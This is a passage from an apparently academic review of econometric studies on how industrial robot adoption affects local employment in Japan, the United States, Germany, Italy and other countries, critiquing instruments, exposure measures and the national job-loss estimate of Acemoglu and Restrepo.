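Japanese factories adopted robots at least ten years before factories in other countries. Their robot stock grew rapidly in the 1980s and then levelled off or fell, which makes it hard to find a foreign country whose adoption could serve as the instrument. Three economists first tried German adoption and later abandoned it.

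In their 2019 draft *Robot, Employment, and Population*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito studied about 300 Japanese commuting zones from 2002 to 2017. They counted only articulated robots, which have at least three rotary joints and move somewhat like a human arm. Their instrument combined each zone's industry mix in 1987 with the growth of robots in the same industries in Germany.

A zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had an employment-to-population ratio 0.45 percentage points lower, which resembles the American result. But employment had risen by 1.36% and population by 2.25%. To a close approximation,

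change in ratio ≈ ratio × (employment growth − population growth)

and with a starting ratio of about 0.59 this gives a fall of about 0.5 points. The ratio fell because these places gained or kept residents faster than they gained jobs. The American case is different, since exposed zones there lost both jobs and, less certainly, people.

Adachi and colleagues suggest that factory jobs keep shops, schools and hospitals open, which keeps non-working residents from leaving. They have no direct evidence for this. Another explanation is that successful car towns would have kept growing while much of rural Japan lost people, even without robots. Transport machinery was the only industry with a substantial rise in articulated robots, at 19 per thousand workers, and the number fell in most others. The design therefore compares places such as Toyota and Hamamatsu with the rest of the country. A worldwide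 boom in car sales would have increased both robot purchases in Germany and jobs in Toyota, and the German instrument could not have removed its effect.

The draft's exposure figures are also inconsistent. A zone's exposure is an average of its industries' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, 0.019 robots per worker, but the reported maximum across zones is 0.060. The signs of the estimates are therefore more informative than the estimated effect per robot.

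### Falling robot prices as the instrument

The finished study uses the price of robots instead. For *Robots and Employment* (2022), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* published in 2024, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito digitised Japan Robot Association records going back to 1978. The records give the number and value of robots sold to each industry for each application, such as welding, assembly or handling. Dividing value by number gives an average price for each application in each year.

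Industries use different robots, so they face different prices. In 1982 makers of transport machinery spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery spent 3% and 76%. The price index for industry i in year t is

ln p(i, t) = Σ s(a, i) × ln p(a, t)

where the sum runs over applications, s(a, i) is the application's share of the industry's robot spending at the start, and p(a, t) is its price. This is another shift-share measure, with applications in place of industries. Suppose that the log price of welding robots falls by 0.5, that of assembly robots by 0.1, and no other price changes. The index falls by 0.24 in transport machinery and by 0.09 in electrical machinery. Welding robots did become cheaper faster than assembly robots, and Adachi and colleagues attribute this to technical advances such as numerical control and electric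 motors.

They first relate employment to this index across 13 industries and eight five-year periods, with fixed effects for industries and years. When robots became 1% cheaper, industries used 1.54% more of them and employed 0.44% more people (standard error 0.075). Output also rose, mostly for the home market, which is consistent with cheaper production increasing sales enough to outweigh the tasks lost to robots.

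The analysis then turns to commuting zones. The instrument for robot growth is each zone's 1979 industry mix combined with the change in robot prices. The first stage has the expected negative sign and an F-statistic of 69. The table compares the estimated effects of one more robot per thousand workers with the American estimates.

| Outcome | Japan, price instrument | United States, EURO5 instrument |
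|---|---|---|
| Employment (%) | 1.94 (0.95) | −1.66 (0.41) |
| Employment-to-population ratio (points) | 0.12 (0.21) | −0.39 (0.09) |

Manufacturing employment in Japan rose by 5.9%, with no clear effect on other industries. Hourly wages rose by 4.0%, while average hours fell by 1.9%.

In the draft, the effect on employment was also positive. The effect on the employment-to-population ratio changed from negative to slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero, because population now grew by 1.75%, about as much as employment. The later version covers a longer period, counts all robots and allows each zone its own trend. The separate trends could explain the change, because they would absorb the steady growth of car towns relative to shrinking rural areas. But no published estimate separates the contribution of the instrument from that of the other changes.

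The price instrument could also be biased. Makers of electrical and transport machinery bought 68% of the robots sold in Japan in 2017, so conditions in those industries may affect robot prices. If a boom in car sales raised employment and also let robot makers produce in longer runs and charge less, employment would rise as prices fell even if cheaper robots had no effect on it. Adachi and colleagues recalculate each industry's price from sales to other industries, which gives an employment gain of 0.53% instead of 0.44%. Using export prices gives 0.41%, and dropping both large buyers gives 0.83%.

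Other checks are less reassuring. Without the last two periods, the estimated employment gain from a 1% fall in robot prices is 0.11% and not significant (standard error 0.26), and for 1983 to 2012 it is zero. When prices are adjusted for improvements in robot quality, the gain is only 0.02% to 0.04%. Part of this drop is expected because quality-adjusted prices fell faster, but the drop makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

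Welding matters as much in this design as cars do in the American one. Its Rotemberg weight is 0.415 and its own estimate is −0.794, where a minus sign means that cheaper robots go with more jobs. The product of the two is three-quarters of the overall coefficient of −0.437. The overall estimate holds without welding and without transport machinery, so it does not come only from the car industry.

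The two instruments may also measure different things. In the task model, robots displace workers only when they take over new tasks, and cheaper robots in tasks already automated raise employment. Japanese carmakers already spent nearly half their robot budget on welding in 1982, so part of the later fall in prices must have saved them money on work robots already did. European adoption in the 1990s probably had more to do with robots taking over new tasks. If so, the Japanese and American estimates could both be right.

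Adachi and colleagues prefer an explanation specific to Japan. Large firms there offered long-term employment, and unions represented a company's whole workforce rather than a single occupation, so firms could move welders to other work. Managers at three robot makers gave them the same account in interviews, though robot makers have an interest in saying that their machines don't eliminate jobs.

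### Ageing and routine jobs

Ageing makes middle-aged production workers scarce, which gives firms a reason to buy robots that is unrelated to demand for their products. This helps explain why Italy was ahead of the United States in adopting robots, but not why carmakers were ahead of textile firms in both countries.

In a 2020 study of Japanese industries, Robert Dekle got variation between industries by multiplying the growth of the elderly population by how much each industry depends on middle-aged workers. He also used a second instrument, which multiplies the growth of computer memory by a measure of how replaceable an industry's workers are. Adachi and colleagues report that he found robots increased employment.

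For an ageing instrument to be valid, ageing must affect jobs only through robots. That is doubtful, since a shortage of middle-aged workers also changes wages, hiring and productivity directly. These direct effects can matter a lot for the estimates. When Bekhtiar and colleagues added the age structure of the workforce and a few other controls, the estimated productivity effect in manufacturing rose from 0.210 to 0.616, although the sample also shrank from 16 countries to 12.

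Altindag and colleagues check their finding on disability benefits by replacing robot exposure with the share of jobs that consist of routine tasks, for which they use a separate shift-share instrument. A higher share is also associated with fewer benefit applications. Neither the measure nor the instrument uses robot data, so errors in the IFR's figures cannot explain the agreement. But the check also changes the cause being studied, since many routine jobs are in offices and disappear because of software. The two estimates can be compared only in sign, because a percentage point of routine employment is not comparable with a robot per thousand workers. Routine jobs are also an odd substitute for robots because Acemoglu and Restrepo treat them as a rival explanation for job losses and control for them.

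### Testing instruments against each other

With two instruments for one cause, a researcher can test whether they give the same answer. Economists call this an overidentification test, because one instrument would have been enough. If a robot has the same effect β everywhere, the estimate from instrument k is, in a large sample,

b(k) = β + Cov[z(k), u] / Cov[z(k), x]

where u is every unmeasured influence on the outcome and x is robot exposure. The second term is the bias. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes β and leaves the difference between the two biases, which the test compares with its standard error. As with estimates from single industry shares, a large difference can come from an invalid instrument or from effects that vary between places. The test cannot detect a bias that both instruments share.

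Agreement between instruments can be misleading, as the two used by Graetz and Michaels show. Across all fourteen industries, they give productivity effects of 1.051 and 1.020, and low-skilled losses of 8.59 and 8.87 points. The estimates agree because both instruments separate factories from farms, schools and building sites, so anything else that raised productivity in factories would bias both in the same way. A test that compares the two estimates would not detect this shared bias.

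Within manufacturing, the two instruments give productivity estimates of 0.210 and −0.990. The gap is 1.2, but its standard error is about 0.96 if the estimates are independent, so a test would probably not reject equality even though one instrument's first stage has the wrong sign. With few industries, the test misses large disagreements as well as biases the instruments share.

Borusyak and colleagues offer a version of the overidentification test for designs that rely on exogenous shifts, which combines several sets of shifts in one regression across industries. For robots, each European country's adoption could be a separate set, and the test would check whether, for example, the Finnish and French data imply the same effect. It could detect a shock specific to one country, such as a recession in Finland, but it would miss the main worry about this instrument, a slump in car sales that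 reached all five countries and the United States.

A more useful alternative instrument would have to affect robot adoption outside car plants. Adachi and colleagues suggest that researchers studying other countries use their Japanese price series, since Japan exports robots all over the world. An American version that left out welding robots would rely mainly on the prices of assembly and handling robots, which matter more to electronics and other industries. If it produced the same estimate of job losses as the instrument based on European adoption, trouble in the car industry would be a much less likely explanation for both results.

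## Repeating the design in later years and other countries

Researchers can also check whether trouble in the car industry explains the American estimate by repeating the design in years or countries where carmakers fared differently. A slump that hit Michigan between 1990 and 2007 need not have hit Michigan after 2010, or Bavaria at any time, but robots spread in all three cases. If robots reduce employment wherever firms adopt them, the estimate should be negative each time.

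### The United States after 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimate shrinks from −0.39 to −0.25 percentage points when they extend the period from 2007 to 2014.

This doesn't necessarily mean that exposed places regained jobs. The estimate divides a zone's relative job loss by the robots it received, and robots kept arriving after 2007. If exposure was 56% higher by 2014, a loss of 0.25 points per robot is the same total loss as 0.39 points per robot in 2007. The later robots would then have caused no further job losses, while the earlier losses persisted.

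In a paper on disability benefits, Altindag and colleagues also study the effect of robots on employment across the same 557 commuting zones from 2004 to 2016. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers raises the employment-to-population ratio by 0.10 percentage points (standard error 0.06). The 95% interval, −0.02 to 0.22, excludes both of Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates. The estimated effect is 0.28 points for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.16 for those aged 35 to 54, but −0.04 (standard error 0.09) for those under 35.

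The small average hides a change of sign. The table splits the twelve years into four parts, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Years | Change in the employment ratio (points) | Total since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | −0.19 (0.04) | −0.19 |
| 2007–2010 | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.24 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.14 (0.03) | −0.10 |
| 2013–2016 | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.10 |

All four regressions use a zone's exposure over the full twelve years, so their coefficients add up to 0.10. Each coefficient gives the employment change over three years per robot installed over all twelve, so it understates the effect per robot installed in those three years.

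In another check, Altindag and colleagues measure exposure only by the robots added between 2010 and 2016. Their full-period estimates about double, which implies that roughly half of the exposure came after 2010. Dividing the loss of 0.24 points up to 2010 by one half, the share of exposure up to that year, gives roughly −0.48 points per robot, between Acemoglu and Restrepo's −0.39 for 1990 to 2007 and their −0.585 for 2000 to 2007. For 2010 to 2016, regressing employment growth on exposure in the same years gives a gain of 0.69 points per robot (standard error 0.09).

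So the two studies are consistent for the years they both cover. The design gives a loss of about half a point per robot before 2010 and a gain of about 0.7 points afterwards, in the same country and largely in the same towns.

The evidence that older workers gained most is weaker. The four estimates for older workers should also add up to the full-period figure of 0.28, but they sum to 0.12.

American studies that use other measures also disagree. Borjas and Freeman (2019) follow industries within states from year to year and find that robots reduced employment. Mann and Püttmann (2023) measure automation by patents instead of robots and find that it raised local employment because services grew. Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) find that some people who leave work after robots arrive end up on disability benefits. This can be true even though total applications fall in exposed zones, since other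 workers there may apply less often.

### Why the sign changed

Robots themselves may have begun to affect jobs differently. In the task model, better robots in tasks that are already automated raise employment, and by 2010 American car plants had used welding robots for decades. But a new robot that replaces an old one doesn't raise exposure, which in the model reflects only newly automated tasks. This explanation therefore works only if the additional robots after 2010 saved much more money than earlier ones, which nobody has shown.

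The recovery of the car industry fits the later years better. American car sales fell from about 16 million in 2007 to about 10 million in 2009, then passed 17 million in 2015. Cars have a Rotemberg weight of 1.295 in this study, so nearly the full effect of a boom in car sales would appear as a benefit of robots. Altindag and colleagues control for the car cycle in the regressions on disability applications but not in those on employment.

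The timing does not match perfectly, because car sales collapsed between 2007 and 2010 but the estimate for those years is only −0.05. The housing collapse may have narrowed the gap between places with many robots and places with few by hitting some of the latter, such as Florida and Nevada, at the same time.

If car sales explain the gain after 2010, they may also explain part of the loss before 2010, because American carmakers lost customers to foreign brands before 2007.

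The remaining possible explanation is local adjustment. Wages had fallen in exposed zones by 2007, and cheaper labour may eventually have attracted employers. Some people without work may also have left, which raises the employment-to-population ratio without creating jobs. Because the zones exposed after 2004 are mostly those exposed in the 1990s, a rebound from the earlier losses would look like a gain from the later robots. Adjustment can explain why losses fade, and the total effect since 2004 was close to zero by 2016, but it cannot easily explain a lasting gain. Estimates of how wages and population changed in exposed zones after 2010 would help distinguish this explanation from the recovery of the car industry, because a car boom should have raised wages.

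### Germany

Dauth and colleagues apply the design to Germany's 402 local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. The average region's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers, and in car making the increase was more than 100 per thousand. The most exposed places are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

The exposure measure has the usual form, with 25 industries and no adjustment for output growth. The instruments, one per country, use robot adoption in Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with German industry shares from 1984 where they exist (East German data start in the 1990s). Germany was ahead of these countries in robotics, so their adoption can't be used to measure what the technology made possible before German firms took it up. The instruments can still remove shocks that hit only Germany.

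The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. The standard errors are exposure-robust, and the ratio counts only jobs covered by social security.

| Outcome | All jobs | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (%) | 0.07 (0.18) | −0.47 (0.29) | 0.72 (0.46) |
| Jobs relative to population (points) | 0.008 (0.031) | −0.048 (0.030) | 0.056 (0.044) |
| Jobs per robot | 0.3 | −1.7 | 2.0 |
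| Average wage (%) | −0.04 (0.03) | −0.11 (0.08) | 0.09 (0.06) |

The second row implies that each additional robot lowers manufacturing employment by 1.7 people. Covered jobs equal 28% of the population, so a region with 1,000 covered workers has about 3,570 residents. One more robot there lowers manufacturing employment by 0.048% of that number.

The estimate for all jobs is precise, with a 95% interval from −0.28% to 0.42%, far from the American loss of 1.66%. The separate estimates for manufacturing and services are much less certain, since each is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The manufacturing loss is nearly three standard errors from zero if errors are clustered by region instead. The evidence that total employment changed little is therefore stronger than the evidence that service jobs fully replaced the lost factory jobs.

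Most of the new jobs are in business services, which grew by 0.64% per robot, against 0.05% for consumer services such as hotels and hairdressers. Dauth and colleagues infer that firms with robots buy more from other local firms, but they acknowledge that outsourcing would produce a similar pattern. If a carmaker moves its cleaners and guards to a contractor, the statistics record a loss in manufacturing and a gain in services, even though the same people do the same work.

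The manufacturing job losses are similar for robots in car plants and elsewhere, but the job gains in services come only from robots in car plants. Those gains could be a true productivity effect, since German carmakers export a great deal and can turn lower costs into more sales. They could also come from a car boom that would have happened without robots. The regressions control for trade with China and Eastern Europe, but not for exports to western Europe and the United States.

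In the years before 1994, manufacturing employment had grown faster in the places that later received more robots, so earlier trends do not explain the factory losses.

The social security records follow individual workers, unlike the American data for commuting zones. People who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be with the same employer twenty years later if their region had more robots. Many had moved to other, typically better-paid tasks in the same plant. Those who had to leave their plant earned less afterwards. Most of the loss in manufacturing jobs fell on young people, who found fewer openings in factories and started in services instead. More of them also went to university rather than into vocational training.

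Reduced hiring produces no layoffs, so a study of dismissed workers would miss most of it. The same pattern may exist in the United States after 2004, where the estimated effect is positive for older workers and close to zero for people under 35.

### Italy

Since the early 1990s Italy has had more robots than any European country except Germany. *Robots and Employment: Evidence from Italy*, a Bank of Italy paper by Davide Dottori (2020), applies the design to 784 local labour markets between 1991 and 2016. Dottori's instruments combine industry shares from 1981 with robot data from eight countries. He uses the German study's seven, but replaces Italy with Denmark and Germany.

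Dottori concludes that robots did no harm to total employment in Italy, but the estimates depend on the weights. The estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers on employment is 0.02% (standard error 0.69) without weights and −1.08% (0.76) when weighted by initial employment. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate runs from −2.6% to 0.4%, so the Italian data are consistent both with no effect and with the American estimate of −1.66%.

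Manufacturing employment falls by about 2.2% per robot in both versions, though only the weighted estimate is significant, and only at the 10% level. Dottori calculates that robots could account for 17% of the fall in Italian manufacturing employment, against 23% in a similar calculation for Germany.

The instruments add to the uncertainty. When he uses robot data from one country at a time as the instrument, the effect on total employment ranges from −0.75% with Danish robots to 2.24% with Spanish ones, each with a standard error of about 1.4 or more. Several instruments are weak on their own, with first-stage F-statistics as low as 2.3 for Sweden.

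The exposure measure can go wrong, as it does for two car towns in southern Italy. Termini Imerese in Sicily is the most exposed place in the country according to its 1991 industry shares, but its car plant closed in 2011, and the regression wrongly attributes the lost jobs to robots. Melfi, in Basilicata, got a new car plant between 1991 and 1993, too late for the 1991 shares, so the measure treats it as barely exposed even though it gained both car jobs and robots. Both errors make robots look more harmful. They matter less in a country with hundreds of car towns than in Italy, where the four most exposed places all had large car plants.

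Dottori uses Italian records to follow about 157,000 manufacturing workers from 1993 to 2016. Each additional robot per thousand workers in a person's industry is associated with 9.9 more days of work over the 23 years. Someone in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 93 more days than someone at the 25th. The gain came entirely from longer employment at the original firm, and workers who left had fewer days of work elsewhere. The data don't include education, so the gain may exist because firms that automated kept their most capable workers.

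New workers entered other industries instead, as in Germany. One more robot per thousand workers lowered an industry's share of new local workers by about 0.5 percentage points, which explains around a fifth of the decline in manufacturing's share of new workers.

### Allocating robots by what workers do

All of these studies assume that every worker in an industry is equally exposed to its robots, so an accountant at a carmaker counts as much as a welder. Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2024), in *What workers and robots do*, allocate robots by activity instead. They use the IFR's classification of robots by application, such as welding or packaging, and an Italian survey that describes the tasks of about 800 occupations. They match 123 of these occupations by hand to thirteen robot applications, for example welders and flame cutters to welding robots. The other occupations, such as weavers,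 have no match. Even in wood and furniture, the industry with the highest share of exposed workers, about 35% of workers are in occupations that match no robot application.

Exposure in a local labour market c is then

exposure(c) = Σ μ(c, a) × [ln R(a, 2018) − ln R(a, 2011)]

where the sum runs over applications, μ(c, a) is the share of residents whose occupation matches application a, and R is the number of robots in Italy that perform it. Suppose 4% of residents tend machines, the stock of machine-tending robots grows by 0.3 in logs and no other resident has a matching job. Exposure is then 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.6. The instrument replaces the Italian stocks with those of Japan, South Korea and the United States, and uses occupational shares from 2001.

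The table gives the effect of one more point of exposure on the share of the working-age population in each kind of job. The job groups overlap.

| Kind of job | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Installing, maintaining and running robots | 0.32 (0.12) |
| Repeated strain on the torso | −0.83 (0.42) |
| General physical movement | −0.23 (0.42) |
| Handling and moving objects | 0.02 (0.43) |
| Intensive use of the hands | −0.13 (0.45) |
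| Highly automated work | 0.88 (0.42) |
| Monitoring machinery | 0.96 (0.43) |

Neither total employment nor unemployment changes significantly. Caselli and colleagues argue that earlier studies of Italy and Germany found no overall effect because losses in some occupations cancelled gains in others. At average exposure, the estimated effect on robot workers' share of the population is 0.5 percentage points, equal to the share's actual growth between 2011 and 2018.

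The result for physically straining jobs is less robust. The estimate is only two standard errors from zero, comes from one of seven tests, and loses significance when the instrument is based on all non-European countries. The result is plausible because robots are good at lifting, but the evidence for it is weak.

The measure also uses less local information than its name suggests. Census data on industries do not record occupations by place, so Caselli and colleagues multiply each industry's local share of jobs by that industry's national mix of occupations. Two towns with the same industry mix therefore get the same score, even if one has the factories and the other the head offices. The method changes how much each industry counts, but local differences in exposure still come only from the industry mix.

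Using logarithms also has a drawback, because an increase from 10 robots to 20 counts as much as one from 10,000 to 20,000. When Caselli and colleagues instead divide new robots by the number of matched workers, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do for industries, the signs mostly stay the same but the estimates generally lose significance. Because their main estimates use logarithms, they can't be converted into effects per robot or compared with the American ones.

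A design based on applications avoids the dependence on cars but depends heavily on robots that feed and unload machines, which have a Rotemberg weight of 0.86. These robots work in many industries, including food and glass, so a slump in car sales is less of a threat. But anything besides robots that changed the jobs of people who tend machines would bias the estimate.

### Other European countries and emerging economies

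Studies that pool several European countries disagree. Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018) find that robots lowered the employment rate across 116 regions of six countries, though by less than in the United States. Klenert and colleagues find no negative relation between robots and employment in fourteen countries, but their analysis doesn't isolate a causal effect.

Pooling hides differences between countries, so the next table gives separate reduced-form estimates for eight countries. The outcome is the change in the employment-to-population ratio, and the estimates are weighted by population. Exposure through the car industry and exposure through all other industries are in separate regressions.

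| Country | Local labour markets | Exposure through cars | Exposure through other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 99 | −0.24 (0.67) | 1.31 (1.29) |
| Finland | 70 | 1.04 (0.67) | −2.79 (0.78) |
| Germany | 319 | −0.08 (0.07) | −0.29 (0.18) |
| Italy | 110 | −0.48 (0.15) | −0.73 (0.64) |
| Norway | 74 | 0.70 (1.24) | −3.64 (0.94) |
| Spain | 49 | 0.12 (0.12) | −0.92 (0.63) |
| Sweden | 100 | −0.20 (0.19) | −0.44 (0.61) |
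| United Kingdom | 352 | −0.22 (0.18) | −1.03 (0.52) |

Exposure through cars has a significant effect only in Italy, where the coefficient is close to the American −0.459. For exposure outside cars, seven of the eight coefficients are negative, but those for Finland and Norway are too large to be plausible effects of robots. They are more than seven times the American figure of −0.370, and few industries outside cars added many robots in either country, so some other decline in the same industries is a likelier cause. The standard errors are also not exposure-robust, so they are probably too small.

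The effects of robots are harder to separate from those of Chinese competition in Europe than in the United States. In all eight countries, the quarter of places most exposed to robots also faced more growth in Chinese imports than the quarter least exposed, and in five countries more than twice as much. In Italy, Dottori finds that places more exposed to robots also tended to have weaker growth in net exports to China and Eastern Europe (a correlation of −0.38). Across American commuting zones, exposure to robots and exposure to Chinese imports are almost unrelated. European estimates therefore depend much more on how well they control for imports.

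Robots may also cost jobs in countries that did not install them. Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018) find a more negative effect on employment in emerging economies than in rich ones, and link it to firms in rich countries moving less work abroad. Faber (2020) adapts the shift-share design to this channel by relating employment in Mexican labour markets to their exposure to American robots. If robots brought some work back from Mexico, part of the gain would appear in American factory towns, and a study of the United States alone would count it as a benefit of robots.

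### Comparing the estimates

The next table sets the national estimates side by side. All are two-stage estimates of the effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

| Country and years | Source of the instrument | Employment (%) | Employment-to-population ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | EURO5 | −1.66 (0.41) | −0.39 (0.09) |
| United States, 2004–2016 | European adoption, 1994–2004 | | 0.10 (0.06) |
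| Germany, 1994–2014 | Seven European countries | 0.07 (0.18) | 0.01 (0.03) |
| Italy, 1991–2016, weighted | Eight European countries | −1.08 (0.76) | 0.01 (0.26) |
| Italy, 1991–2016, unweighted | Eight European countries | 0.02 (0.69) | 0.12 (0.20) |

The percentages are easier to compare than the ratios. The German ratio leaves out civil servants and the self-employed, which makes any change in it look smaller, and the Italian ratio divides by people aged 15 to 64 instead of the whole population.

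The gap of 1.73 points between the American and German percentages is nearly four standard errors. If the American standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7, as Ferman's simulations suggest for the unweighted version of that study, the gap is still about 2.4 standard errors. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the United States and Germany, but it could explain the difference between the United States and Italy.

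The sign of the estimate tracks how well each country's carmakers were doing fairly closely. It is negative in the United States while its carmakers were losing customers and positive once they recovered. It is about zero in Germany, whose car exports did well, and positive in Japan, another big exporter, where the price instrument gives a gain of 1.94%. This pattern would appear if the design picked up demand for cars, but also if robots create jobs only where cheaper cars win many new buyers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

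Dauth et al. and Dottori point to labour market institutions instead. Dismissing workers is harder in Germany and Italy, so firms there keep their staff, retrain them and hire fewer young people. Within Germany, the factory losses are concentrated in regions where unions are weaker, which supports this explanation. Institutions may well determine who loses from automation, but they cannot explain why the American estimate turned positive after 2010, because American workers did not gain stronger protection in those years.

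## Reading the estimate for firms and for the whole economy

The local design compares places, so converting its estimate into a number of jobs for the whole country requires a model of how places affect one another. Studies that compare firms don't directly measure the economy-wide effect either, because a firm that buys robots may grow by taking customers from one that doesn't.

### What drops out of the comparison

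Suppose robots affect employment in zone c in two ways:

change in employment ratio(c) = β × exposure(c) + δ × average exposure + other influences(c)

Here β is the effect of the zone's own exposure, and δ is the effect that the country's robots have on every zone, for example by making cars cheaper. The δ term is the same everywhere, so the regression's intercept absorbs it and the estimate measures only β. The main regression has a separate intercept for each census division, so the estimate also excludes any effect that robots have on a whole division.

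The national change in employment is (β + δ) × average exposure. β is −0.39 and average exposure is about one robot per thousand workers, so national employment falls by 0.39 points if δ is zero. If δ is 0.39, employment doesn't change, and if δ is larger, robots create jobs on balance. The local regression gives −0.39 in all three cases.

The common effect could also be negative. If laid-off car workers take fewer holidays in Florida, jobs disappear in places without robots, and the comparison understates the national loss. When jobs move from exposed zones to unexposed ones, the comparison overstates the loss. If a supplier shifts 100 jobs from an exposed zone to an unexposed one of the same size, the gap between the zones widens by 200 jobs, although the country has lost none.

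### Six jobs per robot

Acemoglu and Restrepo also express their estimate as jobs per robot. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added 120,000 robots, or one per thousand workers. That is only 0.6 per thousand people, since many people don't work. The employment ratio is a share of the population, so the robots have to be counted per person as well:

0.0039 / (0.6 / 1,000) = 6.5

They round this to about six jobs per robot, or 756,000 jobs in total. Dividing by one robot per thousand workers instead would give 3.9, but that calculation mixes two different denominators.

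Most of the estimated job loss is outside factories, which helps explain how a robot that they assume does the work of three people could eliminate six jobs. Manufacturing accounts for 0.16 of the 0.45 points that the employment ratio falls in the reduced form, or about 2.3 of the 6.5 jobs. The other 4.2 are mostly in construction, shops and personal services. The factory figure is not far from the German one of 1.7, but other industries in Germany gained about two jobs per robot, so the two countries differ mainly in the effect on jobs outside manufacturing.

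The number of jobs lost per robot also depends on the period. By 2014 the United States had added 180,000 robots, and the estimate for 1990 to 2014 implies a loss of 720,000 jobs, or four per robot.

### From six jobs to 3.3

To estimate the common effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model in which each commuting zone sells its own varieties of goods to all the others, while people buy services such as haircuts where they live. If car plants in Michigan automate, cars become cheaper in Nebraska too. Profits also rise, and households across the country receive a share. They spend part of this income on local services, which creates jobs in places without robots.

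Two of the model's parameters are hard to observe. One is how many people stop working when wages fall. The other is how steeply the price of robots rises with demand. The price rises because the local firms that install robots can serve only so many customers.

1. Take every other parameter from outside evidence.
2. Find the values of the two unknown parameters at which the model reproduces the local estimates, −0.39 points for employment and −0.77% for wages.
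3. Use the full model, including the effects common to all zones, to calculate the national change.

The outside values are as follows.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost saving when a robot takes over a task | 30% |
| Workers whose tasks one robot does | 3 |
| Elasticity of substitution between different zones' goods | 5 |
| Elasticity of substitution between industries | 1 |
| Share of spending on tradable goods | 25% |
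| Share of production costs that goes to workers and robots rather than other capital | 67% |
| Workers' part of that share in 1993 | 99.16% |
| Share of extra income that people take as leisure | 10% |

An elasticity of 5 means that if one zone's goods become 1% dearer than other zones' goods, buyers purchase about 5% less of them.

With these values, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is a loss of 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. Trade and shared profits thus offset about half of the local loss.

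The cost savings from robots don't offset more of the job losses because they are small compared with the economy. One robot per thousand workers does the work of three people, or 0.3% of the workforce. Tradable industries employ 18% of workers in the model, so robots take over about 1.6% of their tasks. Saving 30% on those tasks lowers these industries' total task costs by 0.5%. Since tasks make up two-thirds of production costs, productivity in tradable industries rises by 0.33%, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo report. Tradable goods are a quarter of household spending, so the gain is worth about 0.08% of a household's budget.

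Acemoglu and Restrepo say that reasonable changes in the main parameters make little difference. A first-order solution of their equations shows which parameters matter most. With their values, it gives a national loss of 0.22 points, close to the published 0.2. The table changes one assumption at a time and refits the two unknown parameters to the local estimates. These figures are not from the paper.

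| Assumption changed | National loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| Cost saving of 20% | 0.26 |
| Cost saving of 40% | 0.18 |
| Cost saving of 50% | 0.14 |
| One robot does the work of two people | 0.25 |
| One robot does the work of four people | 0.19 |
| Elasticity between zones' goods of 3 | 0.24 |
| Elasticity between zones' goods of 7 | 0.21 |

The estimated national loss depends most on the assumed cost saving from robots and hardly at all on the elasticity of substitution between goods from different zones. If robots save half the cost of a task instead of 30%, the estimated loss falls by more than a third. The 30% figure is based on a 2015 report by the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy.

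Changing the values in the table does not test the model's explanation of job losses, which is that people stop working because lower wages make work less attractive. To match the local estimates, a 1% fall in real wages has to reduce the number of people willing to work by about 6%. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this consistent with how employment moves with wages in the short run, but their data cover seventeen years. When they refit the model to the estimates for 1990 to 2014, the response falls to about 2.6% and the national loss to 0.15 points. Seven more years of data should not change people's response to wages that much. More likely, many people lost jobs they wanted to keep, and some of them later found others.

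The model also predicts that robot use rises by 136%, against 139% in the data. This is weak support for the model, because its inputs include the actual number of robots in 1993 and the size of the increase.

### Two objections to the national figure

The 2017 working paper estimated the national loss at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 360,000 to 670,000 jobs, with the upper figure as the preferred estimate. Mishel and Bivens (2017) responded to that version in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. They work at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and blame stagnant wages on policy, including weaker unions, rather than technology. They call the local estimates "high-quality" but reject using them to calculate a national figure.

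Their main objection is that the model assumes full employment at the start and end of the period. Spending by households, firms and government therefore can't affect the number of jobs in the model, and job losses it attributes to technology may be due to a shortage of demand. They also object that wages in the model depend only on supply and demand. If robots replace workers in unionised plants, wages may fall because the union has lost bargaining power, and the link the model assumes between wages and employment no longer holds. They point out that the working paper itself finds higher unemployment in exposed zones, which can't happen in the model because everyone who wants work at the going wage finds it.

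This is a strong objection, and it would explain the implausibly large response to wages. It doesn't show that the national loss is smaller, though. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that a more realistic model could make the loss larger, because robots shift income to wealthy owners, who save more of it and spend less. They are less convincing when they suggest that the calculation leaves out important ways in which automation creates jobs. The model does include cheaper goods and the spending they allow, and it would give a national gain if the cost saving were large enough.

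One of their supporting arguments has not held up. They note that the local estimates are larger when the data include the Great Recession, which would suggest that robots do more damage in a slack labour market. In the published article, the wage loss is larger over the longer period but the employment loss is smaller.

Mishel and Bivens also argue that even the upper estimate is small, since a loss of 670,000 jobs over seventeen years is about 40,000 a year, or 2% of recent net job growth. They were right to be wary of extrapolation as well. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if the world's robot stock quadrupled in a decade, adding 5.25 robots per thousand American workers, the national employment ratio would be one point lower by 2025. That increase would be almost 800,000 robots, twice the total in American factories in 2024.

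The International Federation of Robotics called the findings wrong in 2020, after MIT's news office publicised the research (Crowe 2020, *Robots vs. jobs*). It pointed out that the world's robot stock grew by about 65% between 2013 and 2018, to 2.4 million, while employment in the American car industry rose by 22%, from 824,400 to 1,005,000.

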